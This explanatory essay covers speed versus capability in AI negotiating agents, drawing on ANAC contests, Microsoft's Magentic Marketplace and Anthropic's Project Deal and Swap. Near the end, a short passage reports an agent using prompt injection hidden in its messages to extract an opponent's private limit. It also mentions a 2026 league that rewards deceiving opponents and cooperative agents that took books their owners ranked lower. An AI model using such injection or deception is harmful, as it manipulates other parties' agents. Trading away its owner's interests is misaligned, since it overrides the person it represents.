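In *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (1998), Faratin, Sierra and Jennings tested these tactics against each other in simulated markets. They expected Boulware agents to do best when there was plenty of time. Boulware agents got good prices when they made a deal, but they made fewer deals, and agents that conceded at a nearly constant rate did better under both long and short deadlines. Boulware agents also sent the most messages, and when the researchers charged a small tax on each message, the Conceders did better than they did.

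The simulations also produced an accidental first-mover advantage. The buyer always opened, at time zero, before its formula had conceded anything. A seller using a Conceder tactic made its first offer one tick later, when its formula was already offering a price close to its reservation price. Buyers using conciliatory tactics therefore did better than sellers using the same tactics. The difference disappeared when the researchers chose at random who opened.

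### Three minutes on the clock

By 2010 some researchers thought that tests like these left out an important factor, the time agents take to compute their offers. Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating practical negotiating agents*, objected that most studies assumed offers at fixed intervals and a fixed number of rounds. In practice, they wrote, the time needed to reach a deal depends on this computing time.

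The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition made time part of its rules. It began in 2010 with seven teams and ran on Genius, a program that simulates negotiations between agents written by different teams. Two agents take turns proposing a complete deal, such as one covering every feature of a laptop. Each is given only its own preferences, which score any deal from 0 to 1. In the early contests, agents that failed to agree in time got nothing.

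The organisers could have limited the number of rounds instead. *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets a limit of 40 rounds per session for an agent that learns to negotiate, partly by playing against programs from the 2022 contest. A round limit lets an agent think for as long as it likes without losing a turn. It also lets all the agents work out who will make the last offer, which in theory is a strong position. Jonker, Aydoğan and colleagues explain in *Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC)* (2017) that the contest used real time because an agent can't know how long its opponent will take to compute a counteroffer, and so can't know how many rounds are left.

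The table compares a shared three-minute clock with a limit of 40 rounds, where a round is one offer from each side. The first two rows use invented speeds for conventional programs. The last two use how long GPT-6 Astra takes to give a short reply at low and maximum effort.

| Seconds per offer (each agent) | Full rounds in three minutes | Time needed for 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 9,000 | 0.8 seconds |
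| 0.01 and 1 | 178 | 40 seconds |
| 6 and 6 | 15 | 8 minutes |
| 204 and 204 | 0 | 4 hours 32 minutes |

With more rounds, an agent can try more proposals and learn more about what its opponent wants, which is one reason the organisers imposed a deadline. In the 2011 final, the number of possible deals ranged from 3 in the smallest scenario to 390,625 in the largest. An agent could propose all 3,600 deals in the camera scenario if it had 9,000 rounds, but only about 5% of them if it had 178.

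But a quick agent couldn't send more offers than its opponent, because they took turns. In the second row of the table, the slower program uses 99% of the time and limits both sides to 178 rounds. Quick code still helped the agent running it, because it left more of the three minutes for searching through possible deals and let the agent wait longer before making its final concession.

In four of the eight scenarios in the 2011 final, a deal in the last second was worth as much as one in the first. Reviewing the early contests, Jonker and colleagues concluded that "Tough agents perform better" and that modelling the opponent mattered less than expected. But Baarslag and colleagues found that the best strategies in 2011 relied on exploiting opponents that conceded. Against an opponent that refused to concede, some of these strategies settled for a poor deal and others got nothing.

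### What the organisers changed

In 2010 each agent had three minutes of its own, as in chess. An agent had to keep track of both clocks, because its opponent could run out of time and leave without warning. From 2011 the two agents shared a single three-minute window, which made the deadline easier to follow. But an agent that deliberated for a minute now used up its opponent's time as well as its own.

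The 2011 contest also introduced discount factors to encourage earlier agreement. In the laptop scenario the factor was 0.424, so a deal at the deadline kept 42% of its value, a loss of about half a percent per second for both sides. Combined with turn-taking and unequal thinking times, this discounting recreates the conditions under which Rubinstein's model gives the faster party most of the surplus. But the model also assumes that players know each other's preferences, which these agents didn't, so faster programs did not necessarily get most of the surplus.

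The 18 teams in the 2011 competition could not win by buying better computers, because they submitted their code and the organisers ran it. The organisers used five high-specification machines for the 16,524 sessions of the qualifying round. They later repeated the final 30 times on a university computing cluster and got consistent results, so the outcome probably did not depend on the particular hardware.

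### More computation did not always win

The contest's main league moved from Genius to its successor, GeniusWeb, in 2020, according to NegMAS's *ANAC Competition*. In 2025 both leagues ran on NegMAS, a framework that can also simulate whole markets. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, count 42 teams that year.

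In the main league, an agent negotiated with several opponents one after another, and its score depended on the combination of deals. Planning ahead took a lot of computation, because the number of combinations grew exponentially. RUFL and SAC Agent tied for first place with a score of 0.399. RUFL searched a tree of possible future deals and cut the search off at a fixed depth to save time. SAC Agent ignored future deals. It followed a concession curve over time, much like those of the 1990s, and used machine learning to set how fast it conceded. UFunAtAgent, which also ignored future deals, came third with 0.382.

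In the supply-chain league, agents ran simulated factories and bargained with many suppliers and customers at once. For the second year in a row, the winners relied on rules of thumb about the market instead of detailed models of their opponents. In the simpler of the league's two tracks, the 2024 winner still had the highest score, 1.0915, just ahead of three new agents that shared first place. One of these, AlmostEqualAgent, scored 1.0892 by sharing the surplus to reach agreements quickly. This kind of quick agreement comes from the terms an agent offers and does not require a fast program.

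The 2026 main league added a reward for misleading the opponent. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL)* (2026) lists a run of 448 negotiations that March in which an agent called Boulware scored 4,686 and one called Linear scored 4,511. The old tactics were still used as benchmarks, but these scores are weak evidence about timing because they may also reward deception.

### Different agents, different delays

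The contest results are hard to apply to agents built on language models. The older programs exchanged structured offers, such as a price and a quantity, and could compute one in milliseconds. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra would run out of time in a three-minute session before finishing its first message. A time limit that barely restricts the older programs could therefore decide the outcome between two language models set to different levels of effort.

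Most of the contest sessions were also one to one. A slow agent might lose time or information, but no rival could take the deal while it worked out its next move. Mara's agent can lose the deal this way when several buyers want the same bicycle. The supply-chain league is closer to her situation, and Kasbah was closer still, but its scheduler gave every agent the same number of turns.

That scheduler worked because the MIT team had written all the agents and knew that each would finish its turn promptly. Chavez and colleagues planned to let outside developers run their own agents on their own computers. They expected an open market to need explicit rules for sharing computing time, and suggested that agents might have to bid for it.

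## Do language-model agents favour whoever answers first?

In a large experiment by Microsoft, most agents built on language models bought from whichever seller sent the first proposal. Kasbah's agents also took the first acceptable offer, but the MIT team had programmed them to do so. Language-model agents have no such rule in their code, and their owners can ask them to find the lowest price. It is unclear whether buying from the first seller was a mistake, because Microsoft did not report whether waiting would have brought a better offer.

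### A simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a market in which every buyer and seller is a language-model agent. Customers' agents look for a Mexican restaurant or a home-improvement contractor, and each business has an agent that answers enquiries and takes orders. The customers, menus and prices are invented.

The agents can take five actions: search for businesses, send text messages, send order proposals that list items and prices, pay, and fetch new messages. Only customers' agents search and pay, and only business agents send order proposals. A seller therefore can't approach a buyer, and can get ahead of its rivals only by answering an enquiry quickly. According to Microsoft's *Marketplace Protocol*, a customer's agent specifies which proposal it is accepting when it pays, so it could collect several proposals and pay for the best one.

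Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A purchase that lacks any of these is worth nothing to the customer. The researchers score each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The value is twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas, which costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music. The value is then $22. A restaurant with music that charges $10 gives a utility of $12, and one that charges $12 gives $10. A restaurant without music gives −$9 even if it charges only $9, because the customer has paid for a meal that doesn't count.

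The researchers told each customer's agent to find a business that met all the requirements at the lowest price, and gave it the average price of the items. They ran two markets, one with 33 customers and 99 businesses and one with 100 customers and 300 businesses, and repeated each experiment five times. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 from Anthropic, and three smaller models that anyone can download.

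### First in the list and first to reply

Bansal and colleagues tested whether a seller's place in the search results matters by setting up three identical businesses and changing only their order. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. The small Qwen3-4B favoured the last business, choosing it 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors.

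The order in which proposals arrived had a much larger effect. Agents accepted the first proposal in 60% to 100% of purchases and hardly ever accepted the third. Most of the rates below come from *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's own summary of the study. The last row shows the weakest effect in the full paper, and its middle figure assumes every purchase went to one of the three proposals.

| Customer's model | First proposal | Second | Third | First divided by third |
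|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 13 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 12 |
| GPT-4.1, contractors only | 60% | 26.7% | 13.3% | 4.5 |

Qwen3-14B is missing because it rarely managed to pay for anything.

Bansal and colleagues describe the result as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality, but the ratio compares first proposals with third ones. It therefore measures the effect of arriving early and doesn't show how much quality an agent would give up for speed. For GPT-4.1 with contractors, the ratio is 4.5, below that range.

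The larger ratios probably depend on very few purchases. Every rate in the table is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 purchases per model. If so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought from the first seller 14 times and from the third once, a ratio of 14. If one of those 14 purchases had gone to the third seller instead, the ratio would have been 6.5. The highest finite ratio possible with 15 purchases is 14, so the upper end of the 10- to 30-fold range is hard to reconcile with these rates.

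The evidence that the bias exists is much stronger than the evidence for how large it is. If an agent chose at random among three proposals, the first would win at least 14 of 15 purchases about twice in a million tries. GPT-4.1's nine of 15 is weaker evidence, since the first proposal would win nine or more about 3% of the time by chance.

### Was taking the first proposal a mistake?

If all three proposals in the proposal test were the same, an agent that paid for the first one did exactly as well as an agent that waited. Bansal and colleagues don't report whether a later proposal was ever cheaper or a better fit. The three businesses in their search test were identical, and they describe no other set for the proposal test.

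Waiting would not have lowered an agent's score, because the utility formula has no term for time. An agent looking for the lowest price therefore had a reason to wait whenever it couldn't be sure the other offers would be the same. Paying at once was a bad policy, even if it did no harm in this test.

The way agents receive messages may partly explain why they favour the first answer. *Agents*, a page of Microsoft's documentation for the software, describes a loop in which the customer's model picks one action at a time. The agent sees new messages only when it fetches them. Business agents check for enquiries in a similar loop and pause for a set interval when they find none.

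Suppose three restaurants receive the same enquiry, and only one has replied when the customer's agent fetches its messages. That restaurant's proposal meets the request, so the agent can either pay, which finishes the task, or check again later. If it pays, it makes no comparison, because it stops before the other proposals arrive. If all three replies are already waiting, the agent can compare them, and a preference for the first would be a bias based on the order in which they appear in the text.

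Making the agent wait would help in the first case but not in the second, where shuffling the proposals would work better. Bansal and colleagues favour the first explanation and describe the agents as settling for the first acceptable offer. But they report the rates only by order of arrival and don't say how many proposals an agent had received when it paid.

Other evidence suggests that some agents did consider price. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave each customer's agent the three best-matching businesses directly. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than a baseline that picks at random among businesses meeting every requirement. An agent that always took the first proposal would do no better than this baseline, unless the cheaper sellers also replied sooner. The agents may have asked about prices by text message and then requested a proposal only from the business they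 preferred. Accepting the first proposal would then be sensible, because the agents would already have compared the businesses.

The study also measured order of arrival, not latency. The customer's agent decides whom to contact first, which gives that business a head start. Bansal and colleagues report no test of how many more sales a seller wins when its agent is made faster. But if several sellers receive an enquiry at the same moment, the one with the lowest latency will usually be first to propose.

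Being first matters to sellers even when all the offers are identical. Suppose three restaurants compete for an order that would earn any of them $3. If the customer's agent chose at random, an enquiry would be worth an average of $1 to each restaurant. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's selection rates, it is worth $2.80 to the first restaurant to reply and 20 cents to the third. Moving from last to first is worth $2.60 per enquiry, or $1.40 at GPT-4.1's rates. A restaurant could profitably spend up to that amount per enquiry on a faster agent, even though the customer would get the same meal at the same price. Cutting prices would not win it more orders from an agent that never looks at a second proposal. Bansal and colleagues warn that this could lead to an "arms race for response speed".

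The buyer also loses when a later offer is better, as Mara does in the noon example if her agent takes Ines's quick offer. Researchers could test the bias directly by putting many agents in this position, randomising which seller replies first and varying how much cheaper the later offer is. The price difference at which agents start to wait would show how much the bias can cost a buyer. Researchers could then repeat the test after telling the agents to collect several offers before paying.

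Microsoft has published its code, so anyone can run such a test on current models. The 2025 rates may not apply to them, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models. Newer models might still have the bias, though, since Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest in the table, took the first proposal more often than GPT-4.1 did.

### Why longer lists made buyers worse off

An agent can search through far more sellers than a person would, but Bansal and colleagues found that customers did worse when the number of search results was raised from 3 to 100. In the larger restaurant market, customers' total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. According to Microsoft's summary, utility fell from about 1,700 to 1,350 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 1,850 to 1,700 with GPT-4.1.

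The design of the market explains part of this. There were three businesses for every customer, each with a menu based on that customer's order, and the researchers made sure that a proposal tailored to one customer would not satisfy another. A list of 100 results therefore contains at most three businesses that can serve the customer. If an agent contacts ten businesses, including the three suitable ones, and all ten send proposals in random order, there is a 70% chance that the first comes from a business that can't meet the request.

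An agent that took the first *suitable* proposal would not do worse as the list grew, because it would pay about the average price whether it saw 3 results or 100. For total utility to fall, some agents have to buy something unsuitable, pay more than before or fail to buy at all. Under the study's formula, with an average price of $11, a suitable meal at that price adds $11 of utility and an unsuitable one subtracts $11. If all the purchases were suitable to begin with, only 22% of them would have to become unsuitable to cut the total by 44%.

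Bansal and colleagues hypothesise that conversations with poorly matched businesses fill up the text that the agent has to keep track of and make the earliest proposals more likely to be bad. An agent that favours early proposals would then accept more bad ones. But differences between models suggest that this bias is not the main cause.

GPT-4o always took the first proposal in Microsoft's table, but longer lists of businesses barely affected its results. It contacted only a few businesses however many it could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash sent more than 100 messages per customer when it had 100 results, and lost about a fifth of its utility. Claude Sonnet 4 lost the most utility. Like GPT-4o, it contacted few businesses, but they often didn't sell what the customer wanted. In these experiments, the choice of whom to contact seems to have mattered more than the order of the replies.

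A real search for a common product would turn up many suitable sellers, so a buyer whose agent favours the first offer would miss bargains. Suppose the sellers' prices are spread evenly between $8 and $14, and reply speed is unrelated to price. On average, the first offer costs $11, the cheapest of three costs $9.50, and the cheapest of ten costs about $8.55. Taking the first offer therefore costs the buyer an extra $1.50 with three sellers and about $2.45 with ten. The buyer is no worse off than with a single seller, but gets no benefit from the others.

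### Naming the first price

Naming the first price in a negotiation is different from replying before rival sellers. The first price may act as an anchor, a number that pulls the final price towards itself even if the other side would never accept it.

Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, tested this with AgoraBench, a set of simulated markets in which a buyer's agent haggles with a seller's agent. The seller's opening price is always more than the buyer is willing to pay, so the two have to bargain. In the simplest market, where the product was a camera, the seller opened at $550 in one version and $520 in another. In a third version, the buyer named the first price. The table shows the average final price for three older Google models acting as the buyer.

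| Buyer's model | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

Lowering the seller's opening price by $30 reduced the final price by $5 to $15. Two of the models paid even less when they made the first offer. Gemini 1.5 Flash paid more, perhaps because its opening offers were too generous. A buying agent that opens with a high offer can anchor the negotiation at a higher price for its owner.

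These results are suggestive at best. They cover one product and models that Google has since replaced. The averages also leave out negotiations that ended without a deal, and Gemini 1.5 Flash reached a deal only 61.8% of the time in the benchmark's basic market. Changing the opening offer could therefore shift the average by changing which negotiations end in a deal.

Some agents also don't stick to their opening position. Oh and colleagues describe a GPT-4o-mini buyer that offered $480, dropped to $475 and then $450, and went back up to $480 before agreeing. A seller facing such a buyer learns little from any single offer.

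Moving first made almost no difference with newer models. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent took turns proposing a quantity of goods and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The prompts gave each side a discount factor, so a deal lost value with every round, as in Rubinstein's model.

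The main experiment had 2,160 negotiations, and the buyer opened half of them. Negotiations lasted 2.97 rounds on average when the buyer opened and 2.99 when the seller did. Discounted efficiency, the share of the largest possible surplus that remained after discounting for delay, was 66.7% and 65.8% respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. The buyer got 54.1% of the surplus when it opened and 52.8% when the seller did.

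Rubinstein's model predicts a larger effect. If both sides had known the level of demand, making the first offer would have raised the buyer's share by about 8 points on average across the four pairs of discount factors in the experiment. In the model, the other side accepts the first offer, whereas the agents in the experiment typically refused it and kept bargaining into the third round.

The discount factors had a much larger effect than the order of moves. The buyer's average share was 70.9% when the prompt made the buyer much more patient than the seller, and 40.2% when it made the seller much more patient. The agents responded to a number in the prompt, not to real delays, which Liang and Xu note are a few seconds per round. An owner could therefore give a slow agent a patient prompt, or a fast agent an impatient one.

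The two studies are compatible, because Oh and colleagues changed the price in the seller's opening offer, while Liang and Xu changed only who made the opening offer. If some agents open with ambitious offers and others with modest ones, the effects can largely cancel out in the average. Liang and Xu also saw signs that ambitious openings help. When they paired the flagship models of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, Gemini 3 Pro opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus. As a buyer it ended up with 66.7%, the highest share of the three. Its ambitious openings may not have caused this result, because Gemini also reasoned more explicitly about which side would lose less by waiting.

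## Does the faster model or the stronger model win?

If agents take turns and there is no penalty for waiting, the stronger model usually gets the better price. Time pressure can reverse this, but only when the opportunity disappears quickly compared with the time the stronger model needs. The evidence that stronger models get better prices comes from experiments in which agents bargained with each other. The evidence on time pressure comes from video games and simulated trading, so it shows that speed can matter more than quality, but not how often this would happen in a negotiation.

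### A market in an office

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which AI agents traded belongings for 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what negotiating style. Each participant then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel without consulting the participants again. In the run whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants exchanged the goods in person, including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

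Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants didn't know which model they had. The same people offered the same belongings in every copy, so Anthropic could compare how the two models did with them.

| Outcome | Difference when the agent used Opus | p-value |
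|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku in the other | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
| Price when Opus was selling, all four markets | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when Opus was buying, all four markets | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and for the difference in the chance of a sale it is just above that. The price differences meet the threshold, but their size is uncertain. Calculating back from the p-value gives a plausible range of about 30 cents to $5 for sellers' $2.68 gain. The median item sold for $12, so even $2.50 is about a fifth of a typical price.

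In Anthropic's most striking example, the same seller sold the same buyer a broken folding bike for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. That gap is more than seven times the average. The averages may also be slightly too high, because only completed deals have a price. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus may have been better at finding promising buyers, which would explain some of its apparent skill at haggling.

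The gap reflects a difference in capability, not reply speed. Agents in the Slack channel took turns in random order, so answering sooner did not get an agent more turns or earlier ones. Smaller models also tend to reply faster than larger ones, so if speed had mattered, it would probably have helped the people represented by Haiku. This is one of the few capability advantages that anyone has measured with real people's belongings.

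### Losing without noticing

Participants rated their deals before learning which model had negotiated for them. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. People were about a fifth of a point more satisfied with Opus on a seven-point scale, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the two sets of purchases and sales, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage, but 28 rankings are too few to establish this on their own. They are compatible with anywhere from 41% to 78% of people preferring Opus's results, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate preference.

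But the participants had an unusually good chance to notice, because the survey showed them the results of all four markets, while an ordinary user sees only one result. If Mara pays $250 for a bicycle that is worth $300 to her, she gains $50 and has no reason to suspect that another agent would have bought it for $215.

### Telling an agent to be tough

Some participants in Project Deal asked their agents to bargain hard, and others asked them to be nice to colleagues. These instructions made little measurable difference. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. Adjusting for the asking price left a gap of roughly $1, which was not statistically significant.

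In *Project Swap*, a more controlled sequel that Anthropic published in September 2026, employees at six offices each brought in a book to give away and sent an agent to trade it for one they would enjoy. The researchers re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the choice of model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did.

Instructions still had some effect. According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* story, agents told to be tough and unsentimental did slightly better. Some cooperative agents knowingly took books their owners had ranked lower so that everyone would get something. An owner who wants the best book might say their agent had represented them poorly, but one who has to work with the other participants might approve.

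A stronger negotiator also can't make up for not knowing what its owner wants. Each participant in Project Swap ranked ten books, and after a five-minute chat the agent ordered 61% of pairs of books the same way as its owner, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic traced most of the market's shortcomings to this lack of information and found that the agents traded well with what they knew. A few more minutes of conversation with the owner might have helped more than a better model, and certainly more than quicker replies.

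### Stronger models across a thousand prices

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested nine models on real products with their retail prices, from electronics to cars and houses. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other model and itself. The buyer's agent went first, and the agents took turns for up to 30 rounds. Only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. Since each agent had to wait for the other, latency could not affect the price.

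OpenAI's o3 got the largest discounts as a buyer and gave the smallest as a seller, while the much older GPT-3.5 was the weakest overall. But tough sellers lost sales, so getting a good price did not guarantee a high total profit. GPT-4o-mini earned the most per sale but closed few sales, and o3 also closed fewer deals than average. GPT-4.1 struck the best balance between profit per sale and number of sales, and earned 13.3 times as much in total as GPT-3.5.

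The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. The best and worst buyers obtained discounts only 2.6 percentage points apart against a GPT-3.5 seller, while the gap between the best and worst sellers against a GPT-3.5 buyer was 14.9 points. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which may have given a capable model more information to use. In Project Deal, where neither side had such an obvious advantage, a better model was worth about the same to a buyer as to a seller, so the imbalance is probably not a general feature of bargaining between agents.

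The researchers also compared six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The larger versions got better deals in both roles. Larger models generally take longer to reply, so the slower agent tended to win as long as the other side had to wait for it.

Some of the weaknesses Zhu and colleagues found would remain in a slow market. Buyers' agents with generous budgets got smaller discounts, even though their instructions were to get the lowest possible price. Mara might pay less if she told her agent her limit was $260 instead of $300, but she would then lose any deal between those two prices.

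A capable agent may also gain by attacking the other agent. 凤凰网 describes work by Michelle Vaccaro, an assistant professor at Harvard Business School, who has run more than 180,000 negotiations between agents over things like job contracts and leases. In one, an agent used prompt injection, hiding instructions in its messages, to try to make its opponent reveal private information. If Tom's agent could extract Mara's $300 limit this way, it could hold out for $299. The attack would have to be well designed and Mara's agent vulnerable to it, but Tom's agent wouldn't need to be fast.

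### What happens when the clock keeps running

Researchers have mostly used games to study how much slow answers hurt a model's results. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had small Qwen2.5 models fight each other in the video game *Street Fighter*. They made the models faster by storing their numbers with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 speeds up a model with hardly any loss of quality, but going down to 4 seriously reduces quality.

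Comparing the 3-billion-parameter model at 16 bits and 8 bits came close to isolating the effect of speed, because the two versions would have made nearly the same decisions. The 16-bit version took 349 milliseconds per action. The 8-bit version took 222 and won 72.5% of their matches. Cutting 30% of the model's layers to 4 bits reduced the time to 200 milliseconds and raised the win rate to 80%. With 60% of the layers at 4 bits, the model took 178 milliseconds but won only 12.5% of the time, because its moves were so much worse. The extra speed didn't help either, since the game can carry out only about five actions a second.

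The same researchers built HFTBench, a simulated stock exchange that runs on recorded prices. When a trading opportunity appears, the exchange ranks the agents by response time and gives the faster ones better prices. The speed advantage is therefore an assumption of the benchmark rather than a finding. The results do show how much good decisions were worth in a market designed to reward speed.

| Model | Milliseconds per decision | Gain or loss in a day |
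|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, 16 bits | 1,302 | 17.20% |
| 14 billion, 8 bits | 801 | 23.14% |
| 14 billion, a fifth of layers at 4 bits | 713 | 26.52% |
| 14 billion, two fifths of layers at 4 bits | 623 | 12.93% |
| 7 billion, 16 bits | 619 | −3.28% |
| 7 billion, 8 bits | 394 | −12.94% |

The larger model earned more as it got faster, until the compression began to worsen its decisions. The smaller model was faster still but lost money, and it lost more when sped up. These returns are unrealistic for a real market. A gain of 26.52% a day would turn an agent's starting $10,000 into about $1.1 million in 20 trading days. The test also covers only two stocks on one day in August 2024, when share prices fell sharply around the world.

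*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the same models in games that pause for each reply and games that keep running. The six games include *Mario*, *Snake* and *Tetris*. One of the models, Jev, is a decision model, which picks from a list of permitted actions instead of writing text, and it takes half a second to reply. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol takes 19 seconds at medium effort. When the games paused, GPT-6.1 Sol beat Jev in five of the six. When they kept running, Jev reached 13.51% of the target on average, and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 1.51%.

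| Model | Seconds per reply | Score in running games | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| JevK5 4B | 0.25 | 7.42 | – |
| Jev | 0.52 | 13.51 | $0.011 |
| StartLux 27B | 0.82 | 16.62 | – |
| MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed | 1.60 | 5.95 | $0.317 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 7.72 | 2.44 | $0.032 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.97 | 1.51 | $0.511 |

The fastest model did not win here either. StartLux 27B took more than three times as long as JevK5 4B but scored more than twice as much. None of these scores is high, and a model that takes 19 seconds to reply can hardly play *Mario*.

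A slow model can keep its lead if its rivals are weak enough. In *ROAR*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had five models play a shooting game, first with the game waiting for every reply and then with it advancing 25 times a second. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the slowest, taking 3.2 seconds to respond, but it came first in a four-player fight both times, scoring 0.82 out of 1 when the game waited and 0.54 when it didn't. Qwen-3.5 9B replied in a tenth of a second, but its score rose only from 0.09 to 0.12. Wang and colleagues caution that even this rise probably reflects stronger opponents getting worse.

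In a different part of the game, a team of four collects coins while gun turrets shoot at them. The same Gemini model scored 0.78 there when the game waited for it and 0.04 when the game kept running. A simple bot that follows fixed rules scored 0.33 and 0.34, so it beat Gemini only when the game kept running. The turrets fire at the same rate whatever model they face. Gemini could do well against other players despite being slow because they were also slow or played badly.

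None of these tests is a negotiation, and they probably exaggerate how much speed matters in one. A character in ROAR stands still until its model answers, which makes it an easy target. In the bicycle negotiation, Mara's agent can take a minute to reply while Tom's offer stays open. But in some negotiations, as in the games, an opportunity can vanish while an agent is thinking, and how much speed matters there depends on how often this happens.

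### How long should an agent think?

Suppose Mara's agent has found Tom's bicycle and can win up to the full $100 of surplus if it plans its approach well. Say that after t seconds of thinking it would win a share 1 − exp(−t/T) of the surplus, where T is larger for an agent that thinks more slowly. It would win 63% after T seconds and 86% after 2T, so each extra second helps less than the one before.

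Meanwhile, other buyers may get there first. If they take the bicycle at a rate of h per second, the chance that it is still available after t seconds is exp(−ht). The share that the agent can expect to win is

V(t) = (1 − exp(−t/T)) · exp(−ht)

The agent should keep thinking while another second would improve its result by a larger percentage than the chance of losing the bicycle in that second. The two are equal when

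exp(−t/T) / T = h · (1 − exp(−t/T))

Solving for t gives the best thinking time:

t = T · ln(1 + 1/(hT))

With T = 10 seconds and a 1% risk per second, the agent should think for 24 seconds. If rivals take such a deal after one second on average (h = 1), the agent should think for only about one second.

We can also use the formula to compare a strong agent with a fast one. Suppose the fast agent thinks ten times as quickly, with T = 1, but can never win more than $60. In the table, each agent uses its best thinking time.

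| Average time before a rival buys | Strong agent thinks for | Strong agent expects | Fast agent thinks for | Fast agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds | 46 seconds | $95 | 6.9 seconds | $60 |
| 100 seconds | 24 seconds | $72 | 4.6 seconds | $57 |
| 40 seconds | 16 seconds | $53 | 3.7 seconds | $53 |
| 10 seconds | 6.9 seconds | $25 | 2.4 seconds | $43 |
| 1 second | 1 second | $4 | 0.7 seconds | $15 |

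With these invented numbers, the fast agent does better than the strong one only if a rival would take the bicycle in less than about 40 seconds on average. Ordinary sales are far slower. If the bicycle would stay available for a day on average, even GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, which takes 204 seconds, would have only a 0.2% risk of losing it.

Most agents that reason in text are too slow to get the deals in the bottom row. Such a deal has about a one in 400 chance of still being available after the six seconds GPT-6 Astra takes at low effort.

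The risk of losing a deal also depends on what others do. For a seller's agent, h is high if buyers take the first proposal they get, as Bansal and colleagues found most agents doing, and low if buyers wait to compare. When rivals speed up, an agent has to think less to keep pace, so its decisions get worse. If the strong agent thinks for the optimal time and gets the deal, it wins 1/(1 + hT) of the surplus, which is 91% at a 1% risk per second but 50% at 10%. A tenfold rise in risk therefore reduces both the agent's chance of a deal and the value of the deals it makes.

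The calculation assumes that more thinking always helps at least a little. An agent should stop earlier if it has already found a good price or if its reasoning has started to lead it toward a bad one.

### Buying a faster answer

Users can reduce latency by paying to run the same model faster, as customers of OpenAI's Ultrafast tier do. Such a tier changes T but not the quality of the final decision, so the formula gives its value.

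If the strong agent could think twice as fast, with T = 5 instead of 10, its expected gain on the $100 surplus would rise by about $2 when rivals take 1,000 seconds on average. The rise would be $10 at 100 seconds, $13 at 10 seconds and $3 at one second. Extra speed helps most when rivals are moderately fast, because the agent already has enough time when they are slow and usually loses the deal anyway when they are very fast.

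The value of a faster agent also depends on the size of the deal. GPT-6.1 Sol cost 51 cents a game in the tests by Pan and colleagues. If a negotiation cost the same and a faster tier doubled the price, the extra 51 cents could easily be worth paying on a bicycle with $100 of surplus. On a mug with $3 of surplus, doubling the agent's speed would be worth about 45 cents at most.

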